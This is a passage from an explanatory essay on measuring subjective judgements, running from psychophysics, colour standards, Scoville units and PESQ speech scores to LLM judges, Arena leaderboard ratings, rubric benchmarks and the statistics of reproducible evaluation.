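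For sensations of the latter kind, Stevens proposed that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations, rather than the equal differences that give Fechner's logarithmic law. His proposal leads to a power law, *S* = *kI*ᵃ, where the exponent *a* depends on the sense. The exponents below come from Appalachian State University.

| Sensation | Stimulus | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
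|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Wide target in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 times |
| Loudness | Sound pressure | 0.67 | 1.59 times |
| Visual length | Line on a screen | 1.0 | 2 times |
| Sweetness | Table sugar | 1.3 | 2.46 times |
| Muscle force | Squeezing | 1.7 | 3.25 times |

The two laws can predict very different loudness ratios. On the sone scale, a 1,000-hertz tone at 40 decibels has a loudness of 1 sone, and every further 10 decibels doubles it. A tone at 80 decibels is therefore 16 times as loud as one at 40. Decibels are a logarithmic measure of intensity, so under Fechner's law, with the threshold at about 0 decibels, the 80-decibel tone is only twice as loud.

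Most people would probably say that twice is too little, but asking people for numbers also has problems. In one of Stevens's experiments, a listener had five keys that each produced a tone. The softest and loudest tones were 40 decibels apart, and the listener adjusted the three in between until the steps sounded equal. When he listened from soft to loud, he set the middle tone 5 to 8 decibels higher than when he listened from loud to soft. On the sone scale, that is roughly a 40 to 75% difference in loudness, caused only by the order of listening. According to Luchetti, researchers still debate whether the two laws are compatible.

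### The committee that could not agree

The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists in 1932, under the physicist Allan Ferguson. For the final report of 1940, the 19 members argued over the sone scale of loudness as an example. One of them called any law relating the intensity of a sensation to that of its stimulus "not merely false" but meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations.

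The demand for addition came from the physicist Norman Campbell. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) explains his two requirements. Experimenters must be able to put the objects in order by experiment, and there must be a physical operation that behaves like addition. For weights, the operation is to put two objects in the same pan of a balance. If A balances A′, then A together with any other weight must outweigh A′, and the order of loading must not matter. Two weights that each balance a standard can then be assigned the number 2 together. No one had found a comparable way to combine two sensations of loudness.

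John Guild, a physicist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, objected most strongly. He wrote that calling the psychologists' procedures measurement would ruin a good word: "our pockets have been picked of a useful coin". Others were less absolute. The final report noted that some members, perhaps all, might change their minds if new facts came to light, but that existing experimental methods could not supply such facts.

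Reese replied that physicists usually added things by putting them side by side and had mistaken this habit for a requirement. In his view, it is only one way of adding, and sometimes the wrong one. Hanging one rod underneath another, for example, brings them together but does not add their lengths. An operation counts as addition only if it obeys the rules of addition in practice. Stevens went further and dropped the requirement for addition altogether, since his broad definition of measurement did not need it.

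Campbell's requirement looks too strict, because temperature fails it as well. Pouring together two baths at 40 °C does not make one at 80 °C. Guild accepted this, and said that temperature was measurable only in the broad, everyday sense of the word, not in the true sense. But the physicists' objection to loudness had some merit, because "twice as loud" still rested on listeners' reports of ratios, while temperature eventually got support from work on gases and electric currents and from a theory of heat. The psychologist Joel Michell later extended the objection to most psychological measurement.

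Much of the dispute disappears if people judge only whether two things are the same. *Loudness, Its Definition, Measurement and Calculation* (1933), from Bell Laboratories, points out that a physical measurement would be enough if loudness depended only on a sound's intensity. But loudness also depends on pitch, and a low hum needs more power than a 1,000-hertz tone to sound equally loud. Listeners can adjust one tone until it matches the other in loudness, and engineers built averages of such matches into the filters of sound-level meters. In *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, Stevens (1958) considered it poor psychophysics to use the observer only as a "null instrument" for detecting equality or difference, but this approach turned out to be the most useful one for building instruments.

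### Seventeen pairs of eyes

The best example is colour, and Guild himself supplied some of the data. In the late 1920s he and William David Wright, working separately in London, showed people a small disc with light of a single wavelength in one half. The observer adjusted a mixture of red, green and blue light in the other half until the two halves looked the same. For some wavelengths no mixture matched, so the observer had to add one of the three lights to the test half, which counted as a negative amount. Wright tested ten people and Guild seven.

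In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) combined the averages into a table called the standard observer, using a mathematical conversion to remove the negative amounts. The table gives three numbers for each wavelength. To measure a colour, an instrument records the light's power at each wavelength, multiplies it by each of the three numbers for that wavelength, and adds up the results across all wavelengths. The three totals are usually written *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Two lights with the same totals match for the standard observer, even if they are physically quite different. For example, a yellow of a single wavelength can match a mixture of red and green light, which is how screens produce yellow.

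Colour matches follow a law, so the table works even for lights that none of the seventeen people saw. Under ordinary viewing conditions, if light A matches light B, and C matches D, then A and C shone together match B and D shone together. Any light is a sum of single wavelengths, so matches for single wavelengths are enough to predict the rest. Light beams can also be physically added, as Campbell had asked, so Guild could work on colour without contradicting what he had said about loudness.

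The standard observer is an average that few people match exactly, and people with colour blindness may be far from it. It predicts only whether two lights will match. Equal distances between its numbers don't correspond to equally visible differences, and the same light can look orange or brown depending on what surrounds it. The original disc covered only two degrees of the visual field, about a thumbnail at arm's length, so in 1964 the CIE added a second observer for larger areas.

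### From the tongue to the chromatograph

In 1912 the pharmacist Wilbur Scoville needed to know how hot peppers were. He diluted a pepper extract with more and more sugar water until a panel of tasters could no longer taste any heat. That dilution is the pepper's rating in Scoville heat units. The peppers Scoville tested reached 100,000, according to ChemistryViews' *The Biochemistry of Peppers*. The American Museum of Natural History's *How Hot Is Hot* gives 0 for a bell pepper, 2,500 to 4,000 for a jalapeño, and up to 2 million for the Trinidad moruga scorpion.

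The tasters only had to say whether they could taste heat, not how hot a sample was, but the results were still rough. *Scoville unit* reports that the palate loses sensitivity after a few samples and that results differed between laboratories by as much as 50% in either direction. NIST, the US standards institute, adds that results also depend on how much of the hot substance the tester extracts and on the tasters' training.

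Chemists could do better because they knew that the heat comes from capsaicin and a few closely related compounds, the capsaicinoids. Since the 1980s, laboratories have measured these with high-performance liquid chromatography, which separates the compounds in a liquid and measures the amount of each. They convert the result to Scoville units by multiplying the concentration in parts per million by 15 or 16, depending on the convention, so a pepper with 200 parts per million rates 3,000 or 3,200.

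The chemical method still relies partly on tasters' judgement. Capsaicinoids are not all equally hot, so the calculation weights each compound by how hot it tastes, which people have to judge by tasting it. The conversion is also inexact, and *Scoville Scale Organoleptic Test* puts the converted values 20 to 50% below those of the original taste test. The main advantage of the chemical method is that its results are more repeatable.

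Chromatography also narrowed what was being measured. Tasters could rate anything hot, including black pepper, ginger and horseradish, whose heat comes from substances other than capsaicinoids (*Illustration of Scoville scale*). A chromatograph set up for capsaicinoids would give ginger a zero. Neither method measures how hot a pepper feels. The Scoville scale is a ratio scale of dilution, though people tend to read it as a scale of pain. An extract rated 100,000 takes ten times as much dilution as one rated 10,000, but the procedure doesn't show that it feels ten times as hot.

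### Telephone calls on a scale from 1 to 5

No single property accounts for the quality of a telephone line in the way that capsaicin accounts for pungency. Speech can be noisy, muffled, clipped or full of gaps, and these faults annoy people to different degrees. Telephone engineers therefore asked listeners to judge the quality. In the standard procedure of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), people hear short recorded sentences and rate each as excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) or bad (1). The average rating is the mean opinion score (MOS).

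Averaging such ratings treats an ordinal scale as an interval one. Another problem is that the ratings depend on what else is in the test. Stevens had found that when people sort stimuli into categories, the spacing of the stimuli and how often each one appears can change the result. This also happens with telephone speech, where a clean call over an old-fashioned line, which cuts off the higher frequencies, can score above 4 among similar calls but clearly lower when the test includes fuller-sounding ones. So the same MOS in two tests doesn't necessarily mean the same quality.

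Listening tests are also slow and expensive, and no company can run one every time it adjusts its network. In 2001 the ITU standardised a program called PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) to predict the scores. It needs the original recording and the version that came out of the telephone system, and works roughly like this:

1. It lines up the two recordings in time and evens out their volume.
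2. It converts both into an estimate of how loud each band of pitch would sound at each moment, using results from psychophysics.
3. It subtracts one from the other to find the disturbances, and computes a second total that gives more weight to sounds the system added, since people find these more annoying than missing ones.
4. It combines the two totals into a score, 4.5 − 0.1*D* − 0.0309*A*, where *D* is the overall disturbance and *A* the total that emphasises added sounds.

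The developers chose the weights 0.1 and 0.0309 to make the scores fit listeners' opinions in earlier tests, so the weights are not laws of hearing. The average correlation between PESQ scores and listeners' opinions was 0.935 across the 22 listening experiments available during development, and it was the same across eight experiments that the developers had not seen.

PESQ compares recordings, so it does not measure delays that make two people talk over each other or echoes of a caller's own voice. A line with either problem can still score well, even though it is unpleasant to talk on.

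### Finding the cause or freezing the judge

Researchers got from people's judgements to an instrument in two ways. One was to find the physical cause of the judgement and measure it, as chemists did with capsaicin for pungency. The other was to record how an average person judges and make that record a fixed standard, as the CIE did for colour and the ITU did for speech quality.

Measuring the cause works if a few measurable things produce nearly all of the effect and affect most people in a similar way. Because the target is now a physical quantity, the instrument can be improved without asking people for more judgements. But the measured causes may be incomplete, as they are for ginger.

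People's average judgement can be turned into a fixed standard without knowing what causes it, but they must agree well enough for the average to describe most of them, and the judgement must be computable from instrument readings. We also need a reason to expect the standard to hold for new cases. For colour the reason is strong, because colour matches obey a law of additivity. For PESQ it is weaker, resting on the expectation that future telephone faults will resemble past ones. The average must also be taken over the right people, and the CIE was lucky that most people's eyes work alike. Fechner's assumption of a shared physiology is a reasonable approximation for matching lights, but much less reasonable for preferences.

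Finding the cause of helpfulness looks unpromising in general, because what helps a person depends on what they already know and want to do. It may work for parts of helpfulness, such as whether a piece of software runs. An LLM judge is a kind of frozen judge, closer to PESQ than to the colour table, because there is no known law for how the merits of an answer combine.

### When the signals change

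A frozen judge can become less accurate as the things it judges change. Some of the older data behind the CIE table understated the eye's sensitivity to blue light. Deane Judd proposed a correction in 1951, but the original table stayed in use, and for most lights the error was small. In the early 2010s, television studios began to replace their cathode-ray monitors with OLED screens, whose red, green and blue are purer. When technicians used instruments to set both kinds of screen to the same white, the two whites looked different. To make them match, Sony shifted the white of its OLED monitors by an amount calculated with Judd's revised table.

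PESQ ran into trouble sooner, because internet telephony programs stretch or squeeze speech slightly to hide irregular delays. Listeners barely notice, but a program that compares two recordings moment by moment can treat the shift as damage. PESQ was also designed when calls carried only a narrow range of frequencies. The ITU extended it and then, in 2011, standardised a successor, POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis), which handles stretched speech better and covers a wider range of frequencies. Its developers needed new listening tests to fit and check it. Later that decade, engineers built speech coders from neural networks, which generate a new waveform that sounds like the speaker instead of closely reproducing the original. Programs that measure differences from the original can give such speech low scores even when people like it.

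Those errors were accidental. Worse errors occur when somebody trains a system to maximise the predictor's score. In 2024 researchers at the University of Hamburg trained a program, which they called the PESQetarian, to clean up noisy speech and get the highest possible PESQ score. It scored 3.82 on a standard test set, which would have put it among the best systems of its kind, but listeners rated its output very poorly. PESQ had predicted opinions well for faults that arise in telephone networks, but the program had learned to produce sounds that no network would, and only listeners could show that the score was wrong.

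## What makes a judgement subjective, and what panels, votes and AI judges change

Any laboratory that ran PESQ on the PESQetarian's output would have got the same high score, but listeners' opinions showed that the score was wrong. This sounds paradoxical because "subjective" has at least three meanings, and a method can address one without addressing the others.

### Three meanings of "subjective"

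Sometimes "subjective" means that the result depends on who judges. Two doctors may read the same X-ray differently, even though the bone is either broken or not and a better scan would show which.

A judgement is sometimes called subjective because it is about someone's experience, such as whether a tooth hurts or a telephone line is tiring to listen to. A patient who reports a toothache is making a factual claim, which could be a lie, but nobody else has a better way to find out whether the tooth hurts.

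Sometimes "subjective" also means that no reasons could settle a dispute. Two people can agree on every fact about coriander and still disagree about whether it tastes nice.

Language models' answers raise all three problems. Tired graders may disagree about whether a proof is correct, but argument can settle it. Whether an explanation left a reader less confused is a question about the reader's experience. Argument may not be able to settle which of two condolence letters is better, but people often give up too early and could miss a good reason to prefer one, such as the other getting the dead man's name wrong.

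Using a panel of judges makes a grade depend less on who judges, but it doesn't remove that dependence or fix anything else that makes the grade subjective. Averaging five people's grades cancels much of what is peculiar to each of them, but keeps whatever they have in common. Agreement also doesn't supply reasons. If a hundred people prefer ripe strawberries to sour ones, that doesn't give someone who likes sour ones a reason to change their mind.

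### From votes to ratings

Preference votes don't ask for reasons at all. Arena, the website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, turns the votes into ratings with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (The site began with the chess method, which adjusts the ratings after each contest, and kept its scale.) The model follows from one assumption about odds:

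1. Write each result as odds. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 64/36, or 1.78.
2. Assume that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds *r*, and B beats C at odds *s*, then A beats C at odds *r* × *s*.
3. Give one reference model a strength of 1, and let every other model's strength be its odds against the reference. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then A beats B at odds *a*/*b*.
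4. Turn the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. The result is P(A beats B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant that only sets the starting point. If A beats B 64% of the time, the odds are 1.78, whose logarithm is about 0.25, so A leads B by 100 points. If B leads C by another 100 points, A should beat C at odds of 3.16, or 76% of the time. This is a prediction that real votes could prove wrong.

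A program adjusts all the strengths until each model's expected number of wins, given the opponents it met, equals its actual number. A model therefore gains little by beating weak opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the method's assumptions: a chain of contests connects every pair of models, preferences are transitive, and the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs.

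When A wins 64% of votes against B, every voter may slightly prefer A and sometimes pick B anyway, or 36% of voters may want short answers and pick B every time. The ratings are the same in both cases, but in the second they would shift if more people who like short answers joined the site, even if neither model changed. Voting replaces dependence on one judge with dependence on a crowd, which is still an improvement because someone else can poll a similar crowd but can't repeat one user's hunch.

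### Style and selection on the leaderboard

Voters may respond to an answer's appearance as well as its content. In August 2024 the site's operators added length and formatting (headings, bold type and lists) to the Bradley-Terry fit, so that a long answer's advantage no longer counted towards the model's strength. Length had the largest effect of these features. Some small, chatty models, such as GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

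The same technique handles other distortions. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The operators added a term to the fit for each effect.

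Correcting for position is safe because being shown on the left doesn't make an answer better. Statistics can also remove the effect of length, but someone first has to decide whether the extra length is padding or useful detail. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested length corrections in model judges, where the same problem arises. The corrections helped on a test set where length was only a matter of presentation. On Nectar, a collection of prompts with seven ranked answers each, the ranking favoured detail, and correcting for length reduced the share of the top two answers that the method found from 0.58 to 0.52.

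A bigger dispute concerned which results reach the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million contests and found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, ahead of its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. To see how much selection could matter, they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

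Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped, so the two scores did not conflict. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose the higher score benefits from luck. Arena estimated this benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it fades as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a benefit of similar size. With 3,000 evenly split votes, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger but inconsistent gains, of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. According to Arena, those gains depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

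Real differences between versions matter more than luck, because they persist when the same crowd votes again. Comparing versions on Arena shows developers which one its visitors like best, though Arena regards this as a service to developers because a good benchmark should help them find their best model. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public was later ranked around 32nd. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit elsewhere. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a model as the judge, so it doesn't show how human voters would respond.

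Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its evaluation business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

The rules have since changed, but less than the critics wanted. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), issued in May after the dispute, marked a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Arena's April policy (2026) drops the 10-version threshold, so any model that a developer tested anonymously before release now has a preliminary score until it has enough new votes. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like.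 Singh and colleagues' main request was to end this practice by publishing every result.

### One judge and two panels

An LLM judge doesn't need Arena's thousands of visitors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early proposal, describes three ways to use one. The judge can compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference answer as a guide. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models, and 100 models make 4,950 pairs. Single grades avoid this problem but are likely to change more than comparisons when someone replaces the judge model.

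Evaluators usually validate an AI judge by correlating its grades with people's, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) tested whether the correlation depends on who those people are. The test used SummEval, a dataset in which 16 computer systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, giving 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had graded every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and SummEval keeps the two panels' grades separate. The judge was Qwen2.5, an open model, in six sizes. Narayanan calculated each of its grades by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit, instead of having it write out a grade.

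The results for the largest version are below, next to the correlations among the human graders.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

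The same judge's grades correlate fairly well with the experts' grades but hardly at all with the crowdworkers'. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' grades no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the difference. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never got above 0.05.

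The crowdworkers' grades were consistent with each other, which counts against carelessness as another explanation. The crowd panel's average had a reliability of about 0.83 for each of the four qualities, and the expert panel's ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. Narayanan calculated these figures with the Spearman-Brown formula, *R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁), where *R*₁ is the reliability of one grader and *k* is the number of graders. For coherence, one crowdworker's reliability was 0.49, which gives 0.83 for five and would give 0.98 for fifty. Adding enough graders of the same kind can therefore make almost any panel's average reliable, but it doesn't change what the graders respond to.

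The two panels responded to different things. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' grades but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' grades depended more on the article, which accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They were apparently reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, which may be reasonable but doesn't help rank the systems.

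Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right, and some of their agreement came from the grading procedure. The experts graded in two rounds and could see each other's first grades in the second. SummEval reports that their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers, working alone, reached 0.49. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of expertise and procedure. It also covers only one collection of summaries, one family of judges and one wording of the instructions. Of the 13 collections Narayanan checked, only SummEval allowed the comparison for individual summaries, largely because the others lack two separate panels that graded the same material. A similar split had already appeared in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently.

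The choice of panel also affects what counts as bias. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges favour their own answers. A model may grade its own answers highly because they are good, so the researchers collected human grades for 5,364 answers from nine models and had the same models grade them. They estimated how many extra points each judge gave its own answers compared with other models' answers that people had rated equally good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers and those of their model families. Llama 3 8B graded its own answers lower, and two older Claude models showed almost no bias.

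This method needs a human standard, which here came from a trained in-house team. All three graders gave the same grade 81% of the time, yet the average alpha was only 0.28 (0.47 for helpfulness). Alpha discounts agreement expected by chance, which was high because most answers got high grades. If a panel like SummEval's crowdworkers had set the standard, the estimated bias might have been quite different.

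### How many human grades a judge can save

If everyone accepts an expert panel's verdicts as the truth, we can estimate and correct a judge's errors. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. The panel grades 200 of the same answers, and on those the judge's pass rate is 8 percentage points higher than the panel's. The corrected estimate is 72%. This estimate is less certain than one based on 10,000 expert grades, because the correction rests on only 200 answers, and having the judge grade more answers doesn't reduce the correction's uncertainty.

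Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human grades this can save when every grade is pass or fail. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, the judge can reduce the number of human grades needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model passes. In that case the factor is at most 2, so even with unlimited grades from the judge, an evaluator needs at least half as many human grades as it would without the judge.

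An invented example shows why. A model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and three judges each give the correct grade 90% of the time. The last column gives the formula's result for an evaluation that would need 1,000 human grades without a judge.

| Judge | Right answers it fails | Wrong answers it passes | Pass rate it reports | Human grades still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 10 | 100% | 1,000 |
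| Errs both ways | 5 | 5 | 90% | about 800 |
| Too strict | 10 | 0 | 80% | about 560 |

The model's failures are rare, and each of the three judges makes as many mistakes as there are failures. The strict judge catches every failure but also raises one false alarm per failure. All three judges therefore have the same agreement rate, which evaluators often cite in a judge's favour, even though one of them is useless.

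Uncorrected judges can also get rankings wrong. In the table, a judge with 90% agreement can score a model 10 points too high or too low, so without more information we cannot safely rank two models whose true scores are within 20 points of each other. A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, and model B answers the same 80 and 15 others correctly. If the judge's answers are used as the key, each of those other correct answers is marked wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85.

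In the experiments, which used models from 2024 and earlier, savings above a factor of two were rare and came mostly from using a strong judge on a much weaker model. The proof's limit rises when judging is easier than doing the task, as with software, where running a program is often far easier than writing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to a factor of four. The proof also applies to people, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade add little to a set of expert labels.

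Many evaluators don't make the correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rules of thumb. Human experts may also fall behind the models they grade. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says researchers are running out of ways to test models that outperform their human graders, and calls this an existential problem for benchmarks.

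All of this assumes that there are true grades to estimate. If argument can't settle a dispute, the "truth" in the formula is just the verdict of whichever panel the evaluator chose.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

The standard for whether a particular user is satisfied is what that user says, and a judge can only try to predict it. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* with a research assistant they had built. The assistant reads papers the user has picked, profiles the user's interests, proposes ways to tailor its search and then writes a report. It did well on a benchmark with simulated users and a model as the judge.

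The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Their complaints about the rest fell into nine common types, none of which the benchmark had detected. For example, profiles used the wrong terms for the person's field, and some proposed searches were so narrow that they would have missed useful material.

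To test whether the judges needed clearer instructions, the researchers gave four judge models a definition of each type of complaint, six worked examples and the same material the user had seen, then asked whether the user had been satisfied. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that. The study covers a single tool and judges without special training, and the researchers think that training on more data might help. That training would need reports from more users, and the judges would still only be predicting those users' experience.

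(A satisfied user may not have benefited, which is a separate question about helpfulness.)

### Rubrics and expert comparisons

A rubric is meant to reduce disagreement by splitting one large judgement into many small ones. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, does this for medical advice. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

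A rubric for an invented question about chest pain might have three criteria. Telling the user to call an ambulance earns 10 points, asking how long the pain has lasted earns 4, and recommending an unproven remedy loses 6. The maximum score is 14. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the remedy gets 10 − 6 = 4 points, or 29%. An answer that only asks how long the pain has lasted also gets 4 points. Two graders would probably agree on every criterion, but many doctors would reject the tie because only the first answer gets the patient to hospital. The difficult judgement is how many points each criterion should carry, and the rubric's writer makes it before grading starts.

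Rubrics also don't make grading fully uniform. When OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians', the agreement score was 0.71 (macro F1, where 1 is perfect), about the same as physicians' agreement with each other.

GDPval, OpenAI's blind comparison of models' work with that of professionals, covers 44 occupations and has no fixed criteria for its main result. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Because the opponent is a paid human, the score has a clearer reference point than a rating on a leaderboard that contains only models. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time, which is close to the human figure, but that figure is low. Dorner and colleagues also argue that agreement alone doesn't show that a grader ranks models correctly. The testing company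 Artificial Analysis nevertheless runs a version called GDPval-AA in which a language model does the comparing, which makes it practical to rate new models as they appear.

*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, used human experts as graders. Its creators concede that a different group of evaluators would produce different scores. They also expect adding newer models to become steadily harder as they lose access to the experts who graded the old ones. A judge model can keep grading as long as someone keeps a copy of it, but its grades may have been wrong from the start.

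### "A machine scores it, so no judgement is involved"

People often defend automatic scoring with this argument. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. A program produces the score, and nobody intervenes.
2. If nobody intervenes, the score does not depend on anyone's judgement.
3. A score that does not depend on anyone's judgement is not subjective.

The first premise is true of answer keys, software tests and LLM judges, but LLM judges show how little it establishes. A judge model learned to grade from text that people wrote, and it may give different verdicts on the same case. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that GPT-4o mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at an ordinary level of randomness.

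A score produced by a machine can still depend on human judgement, as Arena's changelog shows. In June 2026 the site opened a leaderboard that ranked agents partly by how they and their users behave, rather than by votes alone. One measure was how many turns an agent took to recover after a command failed, with a fixed set of rules deciding what counted as a failure. In October the operators replaced both the rules and the measure. The rules had mistaken empty search results for failures and missed some real errors, so a judge model now decides what counts as a failure. The old measure had given no credit to agents that never failed, so the new one counts failures per command. Many models changed places. A machine produced both scores, and they differed because people had redefined reliability.

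The decision doesn't seem arbitrary, because the operators gave reasons for it and a measure of reliability that leaves out agents because they made no mistakes is hard to defend. So the score depended on human judgement, but it wasn't subjective in the sense that people couldn't argue about it with reasons.

The third premise fails when an evaluator wants to measure an experience. A program can count how often users download a file an agent made, and nobody's opinion affects the count. But if an evaluator uses the count to measure satisfaction, it stands for something only the users can report, and some of them may have downloaded the file to find out what was wrong with it.

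Automatic scoring does apply the same rule to every model, whoever runs the program. How useful that is depends on whether others can check the rule. Anyone who doubts an answer in GSM8K's key can redo the calculation. But no calculation can show that calling an ambulance deserves 10 points and a question about the pain deserves 4. Someone who doubts those scores can ask the doctors for their reasons, and may find them convincing.

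## Reproducibility: when a repeated evaluation should give the same result

Applying the same rule to every model doesn't guarantee the same score twice. Because a model's answers are partly random, a few items may come out differently if someone runs GSM8K again tomorrow with the same program and answer key. Whether that matters depends on what else changed between the two runs. Researchers use the word "reproducibility" loosely, and it helps to keep three kinds of repetition apart:

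1. Repeatability: the same team runs the same items again on the same set-up.
2. Reproducibility: another team runs the same items on its own set-up, with different computers, testing software or prompt wording.
3. Replication on new items: someone writes fresh items by the same recipe and gives them to the same models.

We shouldn't expect a repeated evaluation to give exactly the same number. To call two results "the same", we need to know how far apart they could be if nothing important had changed.

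### Where the variation comes from

Randomness in a model's answers can noticeably change its score. If a model's chances of answering the 500 items of a benchmark correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the difference in score between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for evaluators, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

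Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable next word, only partly prevents answers from varying. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, answers still vary, for instance because providers process many requests in one batch. Batching can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them, which can change the model's choice between two words that are almost equally probable.

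Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. If a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, random answering contributes 1/6 to the variance of an item's score and differences between items contribute 1/12, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on the items it usually got right and always fails the rest. Reruns then agree perfectly, but differences between items contribute the whole 1/4. The score therefore estimates the model's skill with the same uncertainty as before, and averaging several answers to each item no longer reduces that uncertainty.

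Changing the set-up can have larger effects, such as the six-point spread on GPQA-Diamond and the ten-point drop on GSM8K described earlier. NAAIMES adds that some providers serve a model with rounded weights (quantisation) or let it read less text at once. Scores also depend on how much a model may write before it answers. More writing generally helps but costs more. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, warns that a fixed budget can understate what some systems can do or change their ranking. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold.

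A new version of a benchmark can stretch its scale. The evaluator METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Costa compared seven models measured on both the old and new versions of METR's benchmark. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). Joining the two series without a correction may therefore show a change in the pace of progress that comes from the test.

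Providers can also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes a check that compares answers to the same questions at different times. The check also compares two samples from one unchanged model to show how much apparent drift arises by chance. The researchers also use equivalence tests to assess whether a difference lies within bounds set beforehand. These tests matter because finding no significant difference may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

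### How large a lead has to be

For random answering and the choice of items, statistics can supply the margin. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a large population of similar ones. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical error due to chance, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

An accuracy of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.16/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

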